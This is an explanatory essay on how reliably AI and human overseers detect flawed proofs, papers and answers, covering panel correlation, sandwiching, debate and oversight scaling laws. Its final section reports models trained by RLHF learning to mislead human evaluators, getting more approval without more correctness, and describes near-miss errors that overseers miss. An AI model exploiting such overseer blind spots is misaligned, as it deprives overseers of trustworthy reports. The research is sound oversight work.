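DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp agreed with human annotators on 71% of proofs when it judged them directly with the help of reference proofs. The best direct judge, Gemini 3 Pro, reached 84%. DeepSeek's agreement rose to 95%, without reference proofs, when it only translated each step into formal notation and a theorem prover checked the logic. This method suits puzzles built from formal rules unusually well, and ordinary mathematical prose would be much harder to translate.

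Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use proofs in a formal language simple enough for a program to decide whether each step is valid, so they need no human labels. They tested 24 models and found that models often write proofs containing logical errors that they recognise and reject when shown the same inference on its own.

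GPT-5.5 showed a related inconsistency in Kong and colleagues' tests. It made relatively few reasoning errors in its own proofs but accepted 74 invalid proofs containing such errors. Whether a model detects a bad inference evidently depends on the setting as well as on the model's knowledge. One remedy worth testing is to show an overseer one inference at a time, without the surrounding text.

### Reviewing whole papers

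Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints, half in astrophysics and half in machine learning. The errors concerned mathematics, numbers, citations or general matters such as contradictions between sections, and each type could be subtle, clear or blatant. A subtle numerical error, for example, changes a second decimal place between the abstract and the main text, a clear one swaps two digits, and a blatant one makes percentages add up to more than 100. They made three altered copies of each paper, usually with one error of each type per copy, and kept one copy unaltered.

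Twelve reviewing systems then looked for the errors. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Code each counted as two systems, because they reviewed the papers once with a one-sentence prompt and once with 978 lines of instructions. Claude Code is an agent that here ran on Opus 4.7 and could also run scripts and download papers. The table shows the share of errors each system found.

| Reviewer | Astrophysics, short prompt | Astrophysics, long prompt | Machine learning, short prompt | Machine learning, long prompt |
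|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 60.5% | 61.3% | 63.9% | 81.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.7% | 53.3% | 43.9% | 72.2% |
| Claude Code | 28.8% | 61.0% | 34.4% | 73.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11.9% | 37.3% | 11.1% | 51.1% |

Skepthical, a system that Zubeldia and colleagues built, found 70.6% of the errors in the astrophysics papers and 76.7% in the machine learning papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, which reviewed only the astrophysics papers, found 40.7%. Two small open-weight reviewers found less than 3% in either field, although their developers had trained them for this kind of work.

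Almost every system catches a larger share of errors as they go from subtle to blatant. Skepthical, GPT-5.5 with the long prompt, and Claude Code with the long prompt catch 57% to 73% of subtle errors, while the two small reviewers catch less than 5% of even the blatant ones. The systems rank in nearly the same order at each level of severity, so a test with only blatant errors would have ranked them about correctly but overstated how well most of them detect errors.

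Tools helped only when the reviewer used them. With the short prompt, Claude Code read each astrophysics paper and replied without running anything, and it found fewer errors than Opus 4.7 did without tools. With the long prompt, it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts, and its detection rate more than doubled. It caught 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors than Opus 4.7 did with the same prompt, and 16 points more of the mathematical ones. In machine learning papers, where there was less to calculate, the tools made no clear difference.

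The results for citations follow the same pattern. In astrophysics, Claude Code could download cited papers but never did, and it found at most 27% of the citation errors. Skepthical, which has to fetch and read the cited papers, found 47%. It lost this advantage in machine learning, where it found 53% and three of the systems that used the long prompt found 58% to 60%. Zubeldia and colleagues think the models had already learned much of the machine learning literature. A reviewer who knows the literature can notice from memory that an author has credited a well-known method to the wrong paper.

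Skepthical, which combines models from three companies, has a less secure lead overall than on astrophysics citations. GPT-5.5 with a shortened version of the long prompt came within two points of Skepthical in both fields.

For the untouched copies, Zubeldia and colleagues report the share of a reviewer's flags that adjudicators judged clearly false. This is a check on false accusations, but it isn't a false-alarm rate, which would be the share of sound papers or passages that the reviewer flagged. Skepthical raised 106 flags on the 15 untouched astrophysics papers, about seven per paper, and the adjudicators judged only three of the flags clearly false. Real papers contain mistakes, so an untouched paper isn't necessarily sound. An editor who rejected every flagged paper would probably reject nearly all of them.

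This rate can also rise when a reviewer raises fewer false flags. On the machine-learning papers, the long prompt reduced GPT-5.5's false flags from 12 to 9 and its total flags from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%. Mathematical flags were the least reliable, with 30% false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning across the stronger systems. The true-or-false labels for these flags came from Skepthical's own mathematics module, so that comparison is not fully independent.

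### Pooling reviewers

*How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71 of them, and the worst, a commercial service called Reviewer3, caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93. Running the same model three times caught no additional errors, so the gain came from combining different systems.

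The pooled figure is the hit rate when a problem counts as flagged if any system flags it. Under that rule, adding a system can never lower the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, even if the system comments at random. Litvak did not measure false alarms. If 11 systems each wrongly flagged 5% of sound passages, independently of one another, together they would flag 43%.

The 11 systems in Litvak's main comparison made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper, and someone would have to sort through them. Many must be duplicates, and others may identify real faults in the original papers. Systems that commented more also tended to catch more. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and Reviewer3 made 125, so part of the gap between them may come from how readily they object.

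The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the statements about preregistration (publishing the plan of a study in advance) and about having reported all measures and exclusions. No system flagged their absence. An omission leaves no false sentence to find, so a reviewer has to know what should be there. An omission of this kind may not always be a flaw, since a paper can be sound without such a statement.

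The scores partly reflect how hard Litvak made the test. The first set of errors was too easy for the models, so Litvak replaced it with harder ones, often made by deleting text. Litvak spot-checked the errors and the scoring instead of verifying all of them by hand.

### Why nine overseers can amount to two

All 11 systems missed the same seven of the 100 errors. If their misses had been independent, the expected number missed by all of them would have been about 0.015, based on their individual catch rates. Some errors are harder than others for every system, and models with similar training probably also share blind spots.

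*Checking the Checkers* cites a striking estimate of how much this matters. The original study is Kohli's *Nine judges, two effective votes* (2026), which found that nine frontier models carried about as much information as two independent ones. A common way to define the effective number of votes, for *n* equally accurate overseers whose errors all have the same correlation ρ with one another, is

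effective votes = *n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

With nine overseers and two effective votes, 1 + 8ρ must equal 4.5, so ρ is about 0.44.

| Correlation between errors | 3 overseers | 9 overseers | Unlimited overseers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 9.0 | No limit |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.44 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.3 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

At a correlation of 0.44, the first three overseers provide most of the benefit, and a panel of similar overseers cannot provide more than 2.3 effective votes, however large it is.

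A hypothetical panel of nine overseers shows how such a correlation can limit a majority vote. Each overseer judges 80% of answers correctly. One answer in ten fools all nine, and each overseer errs independently on one in nine of the rest. The correlation between any two overseers' errors is then 0.44. A majority vote is right 90% of the time, compared with 98% for nine equally accurate overseers whose errors are independent.

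In this example, the panel is unanimous on 41% of answers, and about a quarter of those verdicts are wrong. When it splits, the majority is almost always right. Real panels will not divide so neatly, but the example shows why agreement between models is weak evidence that they are right. Zubeldia and colleagues used three models to decide whether a review had identified a planted error, and all three agreed 93.5% of the time. Their agreement is reassuring only to the extent that the models make different mistakes, and a person checked their decisions for just one paper.

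*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested small models alone and in panels. Sixteen models with up to 14 billion parameters marked answers correct or incorrect by comparing them with a reference answer, giving 64,824 verdicts for each model in each setting. The best single model, Phi-4, was right 89.55% of the time, and the best panel of three, drawn from the top five models, was right 89.61% of the time. If the panel's members had erred independently, it would have been right about 97% of the time.

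Faulty reference labels may explain part of this disappointing result. On ARC-Easy, which consists of multiple-choice science questions, all five top models scored between 87.8% and 88.1%. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a passage, they scored between 79.3% and 79.8%. Laddha and colleagues attribute the low HellaSwag scores to the common sense the questions require, but the overseers were given the right answer and only had to compare it with the student model's choice. A program produced the labels by extracting that choice and checking it against the answer key. If the program extracted some of the choices incorrectly, every competent overseer would lose marks on the same items, and combining their verdicts in a panel could not recover those marks.

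In the debates, three models gave verdicts, criticised one another's reasoning and revised their verdicts for up to five rounds. Every debate ended with accuracy at least 0.7 percentage points lower than its strongest member had achieved alone. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a confident but wrong model can talk another out of a correct verdict, and that a yes-or-no judgement gives the models little else to exchange.

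Litvak's panel seems to have done much better than Laddha and colleagues' panels, but the two studies scored their panels differently. Litvak counted an error as caught if any system found it, and ignored false alarms. Laddha and colleagues used a majority vote, which requires most members to be right, and counted both missed errors and false alarms as mistakes.

Kong and colleagues measured both rates for the "any objection" rule. They trained Intern-S2 on expert annotations, then ran it eight times on each proof and accepted the proof only if all eight runs did. On 94 held-out proofs, the hit rate rose from 77% to 85%, while the false-alarm rate rose only from 19% to 21%. If the eight runs had been independent, the rule would have rejected 81% of valid proofs. Because the runs' errors were correlated, both the gain in hits and the rise in false alarms were smaller.

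A panel benefits most from members that make different mistakes, such as a theorem prover and a language model, or a reviewer that reads the cited papers and one that works from memory. Sophisticated methods of combining similar models seem to help less. According to *Checking the Checkers*, Kohli found that these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent voters, though another study had more success.

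### Do model overseers lean towards accepting?

*Checking the Checkers* reports a general lean towards accepting answers. This lean is visible on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, where a language model accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, giving a *d*′ of 1.41 and a *c* of 0.28. The models that judged advanced proofs for Kong and colleagues also all had a positive *c*, although GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 were close to neutral.

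A positive *c* can reflect hard material as well as leniency, as with V4-Flash and the mid-solution edits. Kong and colleagues deliberately kept plausible proofs, so some of the apparent leniency comes from their choice of material. That choice cannot explain the differences between models judging the same proofs. Claude Opus 4.8 rejected under 4% of the valid proofs and GPT-5.5 rejected 21%, so their thresholds differ.

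Some overseers lean the other way, such as AceMath-7B-RM and the models that judged restaurant recommendations with long written justifications. A single model's lean can also change from one set of proofs to another. On the 94 proofs kept out of training, GPT-5.5 had a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 37%, which gives a *c* of −0.25, compared with 0.09 on the full set. The sample is small, but it casts doubt on the idea that each model has a fixed lean.

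Laddha and colleagues' main results don't show whether models more often accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, because overall accuracy combines both errors. Their experiments with instructions are more useful. When they told LLaMA-3.1-8B to be lenient, its accuracy fell from 86.8% to 76.6%, apparently because it accepted more wrong answers. When they told Phi-4-mini to be strict and let it reason at length, its accuracy fell from 87.6% to 75.7%, apparently because it rejected more correct ones. Neither instruction had much effect on Qwen3-14B when it gave quick verdicts. A weaker model's tendency to accept or reject answers may therefore depend heavily on the prompt's wording.

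The kind of error also depends on the method of checking. According to *Checking the Checkers*, programs that compare an answer with a reference mostly err by rejecting correct answers, often because of formatting. Tests written by models can also be too strict. In one audit, 62% of the tests a model had written to repair weak test suites were defective and rejected the reference solution. The model-written checkers in *VerifierBench* were also too strict. The same language model may therefore be too lenient when it reads an answer and too strict when it writes a program to check one.

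## What happens as tasks outgrow the overseer

An overseer's results can get worse on harder tasks for four reasons. Flaws may become harder to see, which lowers *d*′. The overseer may change their threshold for rejecting answers. The AI may get more answers wrong, so the same overseer lets more wrong ones through. Or the reference labels may become less reliable, so the score falls even though the overseer judges as well as before.

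The first row of the table assumes that half the answers are correct and that the overseer accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. Each later row changes one assumption.

| Situation | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | *d*′ | *c* | Accuracy | Flawed share of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 85% | 18% |
| Flaws are harder to see | 39% | 10% | 1.00 | 0.78 | 64% | 40% |
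| The overseer becomes more lenient | 44% | 1% | 2.12 | 1.22 | 71% | 36% |
| Only 5% of answers are correct | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 | 80.5% | 81% |
| One label in five is wrong | 66% | 24% | 1.12 | 0.15 | 71% | 31% (really 18%) |

An accuracy of 71% could mean that an overseer has become lenient or that a fifth of the test is mislabelled. Leniency calls for a stricter instruction, but fixing the labels requires better specialists.

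When correct answers become rare, accuracy falls by less than five points, but four in five of the accepted answers are now wrong. The earlier formula for the flawed share is easier to use in odds:

odds that an accepted answer is flawed = odds that a submitted answer is flawed × (1 − *H*) / (1 − *F*)

For this overseer, the last factor is 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22. When half the answers are correct, review lowers the odds that an answer is wrong from 1 to 0.22, so 18% of accepted answers are wrong. When only 5% are correct, the odds fall from 19 to 4.2, so 81% of accepted answers are wrong. To bring that share back to 18% without rejecting more correct answers, the overseer would need to catch 98.9% of the wrong ones, which takes a *d*′ of about 3.6. The overseer could also reach 18% at the old *d*′ by being stricter, but it would then reject about 73% of the few correct answers.

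### Harder problems

Zhou and colleagues measured both error rates as problems got harder. They had 15 language models, the strongest of them from 2024 and 2025, attempt 4,444 problems in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, then judge one another's solutions without an answer key. They based each problem's difficulty on how often the 15 models solved it.

As problems got harder, the models accepted fewer of the correct solutions, but their rejection of wrong solutions showed no consistent trend. In the terms used here, the false-alarm rate rose and the hit rate did not reliably change, so *d*′ fell. Most people would instead expect an overseer to start accepting wrong solutions when problems become too hard for it.

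Case studies suggested one reason the models rejected correct answers. The models tended to solve the problem themselves and compare answers, and on hard problems their own solution was often wrong. Zhou and colleagues used another model to look for such mistakes across many verdicts. It found them in 39.1% of the wrongful rejections on hard problems, leaving more than half unexplained.

A simple model shows why this habit damages one rate more than the other. Suppose an overseer solves a problem correctly with probability *s* and accepts a submitted answer only if it matches. Let *m* be the chance that, when the overseer and the submitted answer are both wrong, they are wrong in the same way. Then

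*F* = 1 − *s*

*H* = 1 − (1 − *s*)*m*

| Overseer solves the problem | Wrong answers coincide (*m*) | False-alarm rate | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 10% | 10% | 99% |
| 30% of the time | 10% | 70% | 93% |
| 90% of the time | 50% | 10% | 95% |
| 30% of the time | 50% | 70% | 65% |

When there are many possible wrong answers, an overseer who cannot solve the problem still rejects most errors, but only because they differ from its own wrong answer. This protection disappears when the two wrong answers match, as they will if the problem has a tempting misconception or only a few options. In the last row, the overseer averages 47.5% over equal numbers of correct and wrong answers, which is worse than chance. Real overseers also read the working, so their results should be less extreme. Still, the models in the experiment scored below chance on hard verbal reasoning problems,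 which were all multiple-choice, and matching errors may be part of the reason.

Two features of the experiment complicate the result. A solution counted as correct if its final answer matched the key, so rejecting a solution that reached the right answer through bad reasoning counted as a false alarm. Such lucky guesses make up more of the correct answers on hard multiple-choice problems, although the same trend appeared in mathematics, where they are rarer. Errors in the answer key also make a problem look hard, because models that solve it correctly are marked wrong. The hardest quarter of the problems therefore probably contains more than its share of bad labels.

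### Stronger answer-writers and stronger overseers

The hit rate fell when the solutions came from stronger models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. To keep the comparison fair, Zhou and colleagues used only problems on which every model had produced at least one wrong solution. Weaker models contradicted themselves or made other surface-level errors, while stronger ones tended to make an early mistake, such as missing a case, and then reason consistently from it.

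If Qwen2.5-72B accepted nearly all correct solutions from both models, its checking would cut the odds of a wrong answer by about two thirds for the weaker model but only about a sixth for the stronger one. Overseers also accepted slightly more of the strong models' correct solutions, so both correct and incorrect solutions from strong models look better to them. If researchers report only *c*, part of this change will look like leniency.

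Filtering answers through an overseer can bring a weaker model close to a stronger one. On 181 moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B led Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points. When GPT-4o discarded the solutions it classified as wrong, the lead shrank to 2.5 points.

Replacing the overseer with a better problem-solver helps on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Across all problems, judging accuracy rose nearly linearly with problem-solving ability, but this trend came mostly from problems of medium difficulty. On hard mathematics problems, which the 15 models solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of wrong answers rejected and the share of correct answers accepted) levelled off at around 65%, even for the most capable overseers. On hard problems in the other two subjects, it barely rose with the overseer's ability. GPT-4o was little better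 than Qwen2.5-7B, a far smaller model, at filtering the work of strong models, because both missed most of the errors.

These comparisons group problems by how many models could solve them. Grouping them by whether the overseer itself could solve them is more direct. According to Zhou and colleagues, *No Free Labels* (Krumdick and colleagues, 2025) found that an evaluator's performance changes significantly with its ability to answer the question.

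### Tasks that specialists can judge and the overseer cannot

Anthropic's proposal to have specialists check what laypeople achieved builds on a design that Cotra proposed in 2021, called *sandwiching*. The model's ability lies between that of laypeople and specialists. The laypeople try to get reliable work out of the model without the specialists' help, and stop when they are convinced they have succeeded. The specialists check the work only after that. If the method failed, the researchers revise it and start again. They want a method that works on the first attempt, because nobody will be able to check the results on tasks beyond the specialists' ability.

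Anthropic's 2022 experiment simplified the design by letting participants talk to the model but not retrain it, and by using existing answer keys instead of specialists. People working with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided.

The size of the gap depended on choices the researchers made. One task gave participants five minutes with stories of about 5,000 words, which take 15 to 30 minutes to read. A reader short of time can still recognise a decisive passage if the model quotes it, but someone who lacks the relevant knowledge may not. Each task had five participants, and the results leave out one from each because those two people did better unaided than the model at its best. One scored 84% on exam questions, where the other four averaged 57%, and the other scored 89% on the stories, where the rest averaged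 49%. Leaving them out was reasonable, since the tasks had not outgrown them, but it means the headline gains describe four people per task who were kept partly because they needed help.

In GPQA, the graduate-level science benchmark that Recchia and colleagues later adapted, the gap between specialists and other skilled people comes from knowledge. When Rein and colleagues published it in 2023, specialists in the relevant field answered 65% of its four-option questions correctly. Skilled people from other fields scored 34%, even with web access and over half an hour per question. The best system based on GPT-4 scored 39%, which put it between the two groups, as the design requires. In 2024, OpenAI reported that its o1 model had outscored specialists on GPQA Diamond, the subset with the most dependable answers.

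GPQA can still test overseers who know less than the experts who wrote its questions, but not what happens when a model knows more than those experts, because the answer key can no longer be assumed correct when the model disagrees with it. Later experiments have kept the design but used other questions, such as the legal and Lojban problems that Recchia and colleagues gave to freelancers, or made specialists the overseers, as in DeepFact.

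### Labels that are themselves expert opinion

On some tasks, specialists can offer only an opinion. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether models prefer the same AI safety research proposals as experienced researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, each in answer to a question such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed a test for. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. They worked alone first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

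Each label in the finished benchmark is one researcher's preference between two proposals. Baig and colleagues kept a pair only if that researcher felt strongly confident about both proposals and scored them at least two points apart, which left 92 pairs. To estimate how well a person would do, they compared the labels with the scores of researchers who had not taken part in the same discussion. These scores agreed with the labels 77% of the time on the 85 pairs the team could check.

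The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the labels 60% of the time, and the other 18 models were all within two standard deviations of the 50% expected from guessing. Even the 60% is weak evidence of ability, because if 19 models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the top score would average about 60%. Luck alone would probably produce a slightly lower top score here, since the real scores average over two prompts and both orders of the proposals, and models tend to share opinions. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it had more room to reason, and from 46% to 58% in a version where it scored one proposal at a time, which is some evidence of real ability.

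Some of the models' errors had identifiable causes. Swapping the order of two proposals moved a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the original question, although they, like the researchers, had been told not to. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same one.

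The labels need to be checked as carefully as the models. Before any discussion or filtering, researchers agreed with one another 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Counting only confident judgements made after discussion raised agreement to 68%, and also requiring a two-point gap raised it to 83% for proposals on the same question and 79% for proposals on different ones. Discussion can resolve some disagreements, such as the 17% that arose because somebody had misread the proposal. But 23% came from different expectations about how experiments would turn out, and 21% came from different views of how much importance, feasibility and novelty matter, where there may be no error to correct.

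The filtering also removed the closest comparisons, which are the ones most like near-misses in this task. Models did badly on pairs that at least one researcher had found easy.

Suppose each pair does have a right answer, and that two researchers find it independently with probability *a*. They then agree with probability

*a*² + (1 − *a*)²

An agreement of 77% implies that *a* is about 87%. A perfect judge would therefore score 87% on this benchmark, and a model that scores 60% would be right about 64% of the time. These estimates assume independence, which is doubtful. If researchers in a small field share a mistaken view, a judge who avoids the mistake will score lower for disagreeing with them.

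The researchers also formed their opinions quickly, spending 90 minutes working alone on each batch of 15 proposals and another hour in discussion, or ten minutes per proposal in total. A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had the resources to form a considered opinion.

One way to avoid relying on opinion is to score research judgement by how experiments turn out, as earlier work cited by Baig and colleagues does. A model that had surpassed the specialists could show this on such a test, but a test scored by the specialists' preferences would measure only how well the model predicts those preferences. However, much safety research concerns future systems, so its outcomes will come too late to serve as labels.

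### Answers that look identical to the overseer

Some failures occur because the difference between the correct and the flawed answer never reaches the overseer, however skilled or strict it is. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) develops a theory of this limit. An overseer's *partition* sorts its possible inputs into groups whose members look exactly alike to it. Whatever the overseer works out from what it perceives must be the same for every member of a group, because any calculation that starts from the same perception gives the same result.

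An overseer who reads an AI agent's summary of a code change, but not the code, cannot tell a sound change from a broken one if both come with the same summary. Reading the summary more carefully or changing the threshold for approval will not help.

This puts a ceiling on the hit rate. Suppose a share *q* of the flawed answers come with summaries identical to those of typical correct answers. The overseer rejects these at the false-alarm rate, so even if it catches every other flaw,

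*H* ≤ (1 − *q*) + *qF*

With *q* at 30% and a false-alarm rate of 10%, the hit rate cannot exceed 73%.

Mahran shows by the same reasoning that if two questions look alike to an overseer but have different sets of acceptable answers, the overseer must misjudge some answer to one of them. For example, an overseer who does not notice the difference between "a complete population" and "a sample" will apply one rule to both when checking a standard deviation. For the eight numbers used earlier, the right answer is 2 for a population and 2.14 for a sample, so this overseer will get at least one of the two cases wrong.

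Adding a second overseer lets a pair distinguish more only if the second can tell apart two inputs that look the same to the first. The second overseer need not be the more capable one. For example, a program that runs the code can detect a difference that even an expert could not find by reading summaries. Two overseers may each see differences that the other misses, so that neither is strictly better, which is a problem for any scale that gives each overseer a single ability score.

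An overseer gets no warning when tasks become too hard for it to check. Its approval looks the same whether it checked and found no flaw or could not have seen the flaw that was there.

The theory is less informative about overseers who can see all the material but cannot follow it. Someone who reads a whole proof can tell a valid version from an invalid one in the sense that the symbols differ, so the partition imposes no limit. Mahran states explicitly that drawing a distinction is necessary for doing a task but does not ensure that the task is done. One could count two proofs as identical whenever the reader cannot understand how they differ, but then the only evidence about the partition would be the verdicts it is supposed to explain. In practice, the theory is useful for deciding what to show an overseer, such as the full code or a summary, or the cited paper or just the citation.

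### Ruling on one alleged error at a time

When nobody can check a whole answer, people may still be able to check a single objection to it. Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) build a benchmark on this idea in *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*. A reader may be unable to confirm that a 50-page proof is valid, but can often confirm that a particular counterexample refutes a particular step. The benchmark accepts an answer if no rival model can raise an objection that survives such a check.

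The procedure starts when one model writes a question and its own answer. All the other models try to refute that answer or show that the question is ambiguous or inconsistent. If any of them succeeds, the question is dropped. Otherwise a second model answers it, and the question's author must either accept the answer or point to a specific fault, which may be an error or a gap that makes the answer impossible to check in reasonable time. A panel of models not involved in the dispute then votes. A unanimous vote stands, and people decide the remaining disputes by looking only at the disputed claim, the evidence and the debate about it.

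Marro and colleagues turn the outcomes into rankings with a relative of the Rasch model. The probability that model *b* successfully answers question *i* by model *a* is

σ(β_b − α_a − δ_ai)

where β is skill at answering, α is skill at setting questions that others fail, and δ allows for some of an author's questions being harder than others. Nobody has to say in advance how difficult a question is. On mathematics questions with eight models, the rankings were stable when the researchers resampled the data, and they correlated well with conventional benchmarks. They also stayed consistent when weaker models replaced the human adjudicators.

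That last result is encouraging for oversight across a gap, but a ranking can stay accurate despite many wrong verdicts if they affect all the models about equally. A ranking also does not show what share of the accepted answers is correct. If the adjudicators never uphold a false objection, the false-alarm rate is zero, and whether a wrong answer is accepted depends on whether some critic finds the flaw. If critics find 80% of flaws and 5% of the submitted answers are correct, 79% of the accepted answers are still wrong, hardly better than the 81% at the start of this section.

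Shared blind spots are the main danger, as they are in a panel of overseers, because people never see an answer that no critic disputes. They also don't see a good objection if the voting models unanimously reject it. The method works only when the evidence of an error is in one place, and Marro and colleagues acknowledge that this isn't the case in some fields. The judgements in *TASTE* about which proposal is more important would be hard to settle with a counterexample.

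### Extending the curve past the specialists

Another approach is to measure oversight where specialists can still check it and project the trend. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, measure how much an oversight method rewards honesty. They have a model argue for the true answer, then for the false one, and compare the probabilities that the judge gives to whichever answer the model is defending:

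advantage of honesty = log *p*(true) − log *p*(false)

If the judge believes the honest argument with probability 0.8 and the dishonest one with probability 0.6, the advantage is 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate conversations.

When two models debated opposite answers, the truth tended to have a larger advantage if the models were more persuasive. When a judge instead questioned a single model, there was no significant trend, and the judge did worse than with no help. The debate result suggests that debate might keep working as models improve, but Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues call this "not a formal guarantee". The experiment used 100 school mathematics questions and one judge, GPT-4o-mini, and the models lied only because the researchers told them to.

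Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, treat oversight as a contest and rate each side using Elo, the system used to rank chess players. A player's rating in a given oversight game rises linearly with its general ability, but levels off at both ends, where the player is either hopeless at the game or as good as it can get. They fitted such curves to four games and estimated how often a chain of overseers, each supervising a somewhat stronger one, would succeed against a system 400 Elo points above the first overseer. The estimated success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for the deception game Mafia, 10.0% for spotting deliberately planted flaws in code and 9.4% for a war game. Because these rates differ so much, a curve fitted to one kind of task is a poor guide to another.

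The flat sections also suggest that projections can fail within a single task, and the results on problem difficulty support this. On medium problems, an overseer's accuracy rose almost linearly with its own ability (a correlation above 0.9). Extending that line to hard problems would have predicted steady gains from better overseers, but on hard mathematics problems, where answers were still easy to verify, accuracy stopped rising at about 65%.

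Good data below the limit may not show how well overseers will catch flaws beyond it. Suppose researchers measure a hit rate at expertise gaps of 0, 1 and 2 on some scale. In one hypothetical curve, all flaws become steadily harder to catch as the gap grows. In another, 45% of flaws remain easy to catch at any gap, perhaps because a counterexample exposes them, while the rest quickly become undetectable.

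| Expertise gap | All flaws get harder | Some flaws stay easy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 80% |
| 1 | 69% | 67% |
| 2 | 55% | 56% |
| 4 | 27% | 47% |

Telling the curves apart at a gap of 1 would take about 3,000 flawed answers, far more than most of the datasets described so far contain. At a gap of 4, the predictions differ by 20 percentage points.

A better check is to hold out the hardest tasks that specialists can still judge, fit the curve to the easier ones, and see whether it predicts the held-out results. A curve that fails this test should not be extended to harder tasks. Passing is weaker evidence, because the trend may change just beyond the hardest tasks anyone can measure.

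Researchers can still measure overseers' accuracy on some tasks that are too hard for the overseers to judge unaided. For example, nobody can tell by looking whether two large numbers are the factors of a third, but multiplying them settles it. Researchers could use multiplication to label the answers and withhold it from the overseer. However, these answers are unlike research proposals or forecasts, which have no equivalent test and for which the overseer's judgement is most needed.

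## Wrong answers shaped by training against an overseer

Training a model on an overseer's approval reinforces the errors the overseer accepts and discourages the ones it rejects, so the remaining errors are increasingly near-misses that this particular overseer mistakes for correct answers.

### How approval selects errors

Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 20% contain an obvious error and 20% are near-misses. The overseer accepts 90% of the correct answers, 5% of the obvious errors and 50% of the near-misses. In each round, developers train the model until its new answers have the same mix as the accepted ones. Out of 1,000 answers, the overseer accepts 540 correct ones, 10 obvious errors and 100 near-misses, so after one round near-misses rise from 50% to 91% of the model's errors.

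| | Before training | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 60% | 83% | 91% |
| Obvious errors | 20% | 1.5% | 0.1% |
| Near-misses | 20% | 15% | 9% |
| Overseer's hit rate | 72.5% | 54% | 50% |
| Overseer's false-alarm rate | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| *d*′ | 1.88 | 1.38 | 1.29 |

At the end of training, the overseer still rejects 95% of obvious errors and half of near-misses, as it did at the beginning. Its hit rate falls only because near-misses now make up a larger share of the errors. The model has also improved. Near-misses make up a smaller share of all its answers than before, because the overseer accepts them less often than it accepts correct answers.

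An error will instead spread if the overseer accepts it more often than it accepts correct answers. Suppose one original answer in a hundred has a flaw that this overseer never notices. Each round multiplies the ratio of these answers to correct ones by 10/9, so the two are equally common after about 39 rounds. Real training takes many small steps, but which answers become more common still depends on how their acceptance rates compare.

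### A test with human evaluators

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) looked for this effect in people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually relies on a *reward model*, which learns to imitate people's ratings and replaces them during training.

In the reading task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. One reward model was trained on people's judgments of such arguments, and another on general preferences between chatbot replies. In the programming task, a program earned the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

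People then judged answers to 250 questions per task, without knowing whether each answer came from the model before or after training. The 35 people who judged reading answers had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. The ten students who judged programs had ten minutes per program and could run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Wrong verdicts, before | Wrong verdicts, after | False acceptances, before | False acceptances, after |
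|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 42.9% | 58.5% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 40.8% | 48.2% | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | 31.3% | 45.7% | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The false-acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance after training. Training barely changed how often the models were right, but approval rose by 6.0, 9.4 and 14.3 percentage points respectively.

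These figures also help show whether people became more lenient or less able to see errors. False acceptances and false alarms both raise the error rate, but false acceptances raise the approval rate and false alarms lower it. On programs, the approval and error rates rose by almost the same amount. If the share of correct programs stayed constant, nearly all the extra mistakes were false acceptances and the false-alarm rate barely changed, so sensitivity fell. With the task-specific reward model, false alarms also seem to have risen, so sensitivity fell there too. With the general reward model, false alarms may have dropped slightly, which would suggest people became somewhat more lenient.

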